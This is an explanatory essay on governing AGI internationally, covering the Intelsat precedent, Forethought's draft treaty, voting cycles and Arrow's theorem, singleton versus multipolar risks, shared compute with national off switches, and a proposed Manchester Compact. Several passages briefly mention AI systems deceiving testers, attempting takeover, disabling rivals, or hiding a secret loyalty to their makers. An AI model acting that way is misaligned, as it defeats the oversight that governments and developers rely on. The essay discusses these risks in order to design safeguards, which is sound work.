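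Forethought's model for the project is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from its partners. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

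The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, began to take management away from an American company, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Forethought's draft treaty for AGI similarly requires new terms within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, people would know more about how to govern such a project and could get advice from AI.

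MacAskill generalises the idea in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), proposing that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The limit could be an amount of computation instead of years, since AI might do a great deal of thinking in a short time.

Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a leading country will sometimes accept a smaller role later in exchange for getting its way at first. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could count on a stronger position in the second negotiation. A lead in AGI might grow, and Forethought notes that the United States might then be less willing to make this trade. Intelsat's members could also turn to undersea cables and, later, regional satellites, whereas the AGI project would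 have a monopoly.

An interim charter is therefore useful to weaker members only if the leader loses something by refusing to renegotiate. For example, the AI might accept no new projects after the deadline until the members approve permanent terms. The leader must not be able to remove that rule, which again raises the problem of binding a dominant power. A short first term would help, because the second negotiation could then begin before the leader pulled far ahead.

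### When three polities vote in a circle

Even equal partners who keep every promise may fail to agree on a common policy. In the 18th century, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Imagine three polities, Aldia, Brenn and Corra, share one AI system and must agree on a rule about digital copies of people. Aldia thinks copying is wrong but believes any existing copies should have rights. Brenn regards copies as people, who are better off existing without rights than not existing. Corra wants to use copies as servants and would rather have none than let them vote.

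| Rank | Aldia | Brenn | Corra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban copies | Citizenship | Private use |
| 2 | Citizenship | Private use | Ban copies |
| 3 | Private use | Ban copies | Citizenship |

Aldia and Corra prefer a ban to citizenship. Aldia and Brenn prefer citizenship to private use. Brenn and Corra prefer private use to a ban. This gives

ban > citizenship > private use > ban.

Whichever rule the three polities adopt, two of them would prefer another. The order of voting then decides the result. If they first choose between a ban and citizenship, the ban wins and then loses to private use. If they first choose between private use and a ban, private use wins and then loses to citizenship. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three rules adopted without changing anyone's mind, and the polities might well leave the order to the AI.

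Weighted votes don't prevent this. With shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, any two polities can still outvote the third, so the circle remains. With shares of 52, 24 and 24 per cent it disappears, but only because the largest member decides everything. Requiring three-quarters of the votes also removes the circle, since no option can then defeat another. But whatever rule is already in force then stays, which favours the people who wrote the first version.

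Cycles need not be common. If three polities ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur about 1 time in 18, and the chance rises with the number of options. Some kinds of disagreement never produce cycles. Suppose the polities want to spend 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the system's computing power on public research, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own figure. Then 30 per cent beats either alternative. But the polity in the middle gets what it wants, and a polity whose views are always at one end never gets its first choice. A small community with unusual values could therefore be worse off under a stable majority than under a cycle.

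### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. If there are at least three options, no method of combining members' rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking, with no circles, whatever the members' rankings are.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher.
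- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member always gets its way.

Majority voting breaks the first condition, as the three polities found. It also breaks the last when one polity holds 52 per cent of the votes. Scoring by points breaks the third. If each polity's first choice gets two points and its second choice gets one, all three rules about copies tie with three points. If the polities then remove the ban from the list, citizenship beats private use by two votes to one, even though no polity has changed how it ranks those two.

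The theorem applies however intelligent the system is. A superintelligence that combined everyone's rankings into one consistent ranking would have to violate one of the theorem's other conditions, and its designers would have to choose which. This undermines the hope that a sufficiently wise AI could simply find out what humanity wants and do it.

Many sets of rankings cause no trouble when put to a vote, and the theorem does not show that democracy is futile or that a dictator would do better. It also applies only to rankings. An AI might instead estimate how strongly each polity feels and choose the option with the greatest total benefit. Somebody would then have to decide how to compare Aldia's horror at copying with Corra's wish for servants, and polities would have a reason to exaggerate.

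### When each polity can decide for itself

Aldia, Brenn and Corra could avoid the vote by each making its own rules. If each cared only about what happened at home, all three would get their first choice, and nobody would need a group ranking. This works when a rule can differ from place to place, its effects stay inside the polity, and the other polities can tolerate it.

Digital copies meet the first condition but may not meet the others. A citizen of Brenn who travelled to Corra might become somebody's property. Brenn might also regard Corra's practice as slavery and refuse to tolerate it at any distance. Sen's paradox shows that dividing up decisions can't satisfy everybody when polities care about one another's choices. Separate rules would still prevent Corra from imposing servitude on copies in Brenn, but would not protect those in Corra.

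Other decisions can't differ from place to place. A single AI system has one set of basic aims, and once a project publishes its weights, they are public everywhere. Most of the major decisions in Forethought's draft treaty are like this. Deployment is partly an exception, since Japan could use the AI in its schools while Bhutan kept it out of its own. A shared system would therefore do best to hold votes only on questions that need one answer for everyone, but somebody must still decide which questions those are. A small polity would be safer if its powers, like Åland's, couldn't be transferred without its consent, though this right would also let it protect cruel practices.

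### What rivals, refuges and examples do

If voting can't always combine different values, polities might prefer to keep several independent powers. But Bostrom thinks a singleton's main advantage is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers might never solve. It could prevent arms races and stop settlers from using up the resources of space in a rush to claim them. If people formed it early enough by agreement, it could also keep a single state or a small elite from using a technological lead to take nearly everything.

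A singleton's main disadvantage is that if it goes bad, all of civilisation goes bad. When an ordinary state adopts ruinous policies, rivals may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may eventually reach it, and foreign success may inspire its reformers. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no society outside it.

A small model shows how much these outside influences might matter. Let *f* be the chance that a good polity turns bad in a generation, and *r* the chance that a bad one recovers. In the long run, the share of polities that are bad is

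f / (f + r).

If a polity has a 2 per cent chance of turning bad in each generation (*f*) and a bad one has an 8 per cent chance of recovering (*r*), one polity in five is bad at any time, but none is likely to stay bad for very long. A singleton with the same *f* but no chance of recovery (*r* = 0) would probably turn bad within 35 generations and stay that way. A singleton 200 times as reliable would take about 2,200 generations to reach a 20 per cent chance of having failed. One authority can therefore be the safer choice if it is extremely reliable or if people can still reform it from within.

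The model assumes that bad polities don't drag down good ones. It also leaves out wars between polities, which a singleton would largely prevent.

### The case for many AIs

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds dangers that would arise while people were building a single system. Supreme power would attract ruthless people, who would compete for it inside the organisation. A single organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many independent groups would, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to go unnoticed. Rivals who expected a takeover might also strike first. The essay also argues that past unipolar governments have tended towards totalitarianism, but this is weaker evidence, because no government has ever ruled the whole world.

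The essay also lists serious dangers of having many AIs. Many groups could get the means to make engineered diseases or launch devastating cyberattacks, and any of their AIs might attempt a takeover. Groups acting in their own interest could also get stuck in a situation that suits none of them. The essay concludes only that researchers have neglected worlds with many AIs, which is reasonable.

Having several AIs gives people more chances to correct mistakes. If one turned out to have bad aims, the others might contain it, and its makers could learn from the failure. This works only if attack isn't much easier than defence, since a single AI that could release an unstoppable disease would need to succeed only once. Security that prevents a rogue AI from disabling its rivals would also prevent a well-aligned AI from disarming a dangerous one.

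Some writers call a world under one AI "monotheism" and a world of many "polytheism". Whether a world of many AIs could last depends partly on how far ahead the leader is and how fast AI improves. A leader six months ahead would be twice as capable as its nearest rival if AI capability doubled every six months, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. Developers need months to train a large model and often years to build chip factories and power stations, which makes slower improvement more likely unless AI finds ways around those delays.

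Rivals can also combine. If the leader has 30 per cent of the world's AI capability and seven others have 10 per cent each, the leader is stronger than any one of them but weaker than any four combined. The others have to act together before the leader has more than half of the total. European states repeatedly formed coalitions of this kind against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

That same balance of power did not save Poland, because its neighbours kept the balance by dividing Poland among themselves. A balance among five AI systems would preserve those five, but some 200 states and many smaller polities would have to find protectors, though they might be able to choose which ones. The five systems might not represent five distinct sets of values, since rival models today often give similar answers.

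### When competition spreads ways of life nobody chose

Bostrom's outside influences help only if bad societies tend to lose. If they win, according to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the result is an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers tended to win, and the hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should give up hunting and gathering.

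AI could make a polity fall much further behind its neighbours when it gives up a little growth for its values. Suppose a polity stops its machines one day in ten for religious reasons, which cuts its growth rate by a tenth. If its neighbour grows at 3 per cent a year, the religious polity is about a quarter smaller than the neighbour after a century. If the neighbour instead doubles its output every year, the neighbour ends the century about 170 times as large as the religious polity. The religious polity might still be very rich. It loses its way of life only if the neighbour can use its greater size to conquer it, buy up what it needs or attract its people.

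Societies today keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why societies may not always be able to keep such practices. People now live far above subsistence, but population growth could eventually end that. Technology also changes too fast for competition to weed out practices that would lose under any one set of conditions, but if progress stopped, the most competitive practices could spread everywhere and stay.

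Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that win but that nobody wants. Independent powers could agree not to adopt them. Or defence dominance could let a polity safely ignore its rivals, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did until ships could reach them. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three, its probability is at least

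P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed, and all of them assume that humanity survives and AI does not seize power. If each is a half, the result is 12.5 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, someone would have to be nearly 80 per cent confident in each of the three protections. That supports Assadi's modest conclusion that nobody should rule out such a future, though it doesn't show how bad one would be. Competition also helped to spread many things that people value, such as useful inventions.

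Assadi is wary of world government as a solution. He quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. He thinks coordination between independent powers may be more promising.

The argument for several authorities is therefore strongest where bad government makes a polity weaker, defence is easy, and people can leave. Distant star systems might meet these conditions. The argument for one authority is strongest where cruelty or endless work makes a polity more powerful, attack is easy, and rivals can't make agreements that hold. Countries sharing one planet during an intelligence explosion look more like this second case, but a hasty attempt to create a single authority there could start a war.

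### Agreements without a ruler

AI might help independent powers coordinate. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that personal AIs could find partners for a deal, negotiate its terms and help enforce it. AI programs that could read one another's code might also cooperate when people could not, because each could check in advance how the other would respond. Assadi mentions a simpler idea from climate policy, in which countries deposit large sums before a treaty starts and lose the money if they break it. This could deter a middle power, but probably not a country about to control most of the world's output.

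Code can also hide a trick from experts who inspect it. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on a nuclear disarmament treaty under which inspectors used a program to confirm that warheads were real. Contestants had to write code that looked harmless to expert judges but secretly let a country pass off fakes. The winning entry could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. Partners building a treaty-enforcing AI together would have far more places to hide a secret loyalty than a short program offers, and current AI models are even harder to check than ordinary code.

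### Shared computing power and national off switches

Some designs combine joint control with independent checks. In one, governments would put most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites under an international organisation, which would develop AI for all of them. The organisation could cut off anyone who misused the AI. Each member could also monitor the sites and halt dangerous work, so a group that captured the organisation would not automatically control the world.

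Power to stop a system is easier to share equally than power to direct it. Bhutan's share of the votes would be too small to change any decision, but a working off switch there would be as effective as one in Washington. However, each additional switch makes mistakes and blackmail more likely. If each of 20 members had a 1 per cent chance a year of shutting the system down wrongly, it would stop wrongly in about 18 per cent of years. With 200 members, the figure would be 87 per cent. These stops could disrupt hospitals and power grids, which might depend on the system by then. Requiring several members to act together would prevent most accidental stops, but small polities would then need allies to stop the system.

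Forethought's draft treaty uses both kinds of check. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to off switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than a running one, because an ordinary computer must decrypt a model to use it. A country that seized a data centre while the model was running might get all the weights. Some methods can run a model while it stays encrypted, but *Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges that they aren't yet practical for large AI systems.

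Pooling computing power also works only if nobody can secretly build a comparable AI elsewhere. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, so the limit on private computing would have to keep falling. States have hidden large programmes before. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme. A data centre is easier to find than a laboratory, but a country that expected a rival to become dominant would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

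In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill considers another mixture, in which one country would lead but power inside it would be spread among several companies, with strong protections against anyone seizing control. This would require less diplomacy than an international project. But other countries would depend on the leading country's internal politics, and MacAskill warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed human workers and soldiers.

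### The Manchester Compact

Governments were discussing much weaker arrangements at the end of 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

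- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to the possibility that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quotes a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the letter, companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.

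The Compact would suit a world with one shared AI or several, because it sets standards for developers without pooling their systems. It could make either arrangement safer. For example, outside experts might discover that a model was secretly loyal to its maker, and fast incident reports would give other countries some warning. But the guardrails don't settle which humans should be in control. A single government that directed an obedient AI, published its risks and admitted inspectors could follow most of them and still overrule everyone else.

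Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The United States looks unlikely to agree to anything stronger. When Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI at the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, Deccan Herald noted that the United States had already rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of the technology. Shared standards would require less of the United States than shared control, so Britain may have a better chance of getting it to agree to them.

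A rule protecting the self-government of countries without advanced AI would be a natural fifth guardrail. States could agree to it now without giving up much, while nobody can break it yet. But most small states have no seat of their own at the G20, so someone else would have to propose it.
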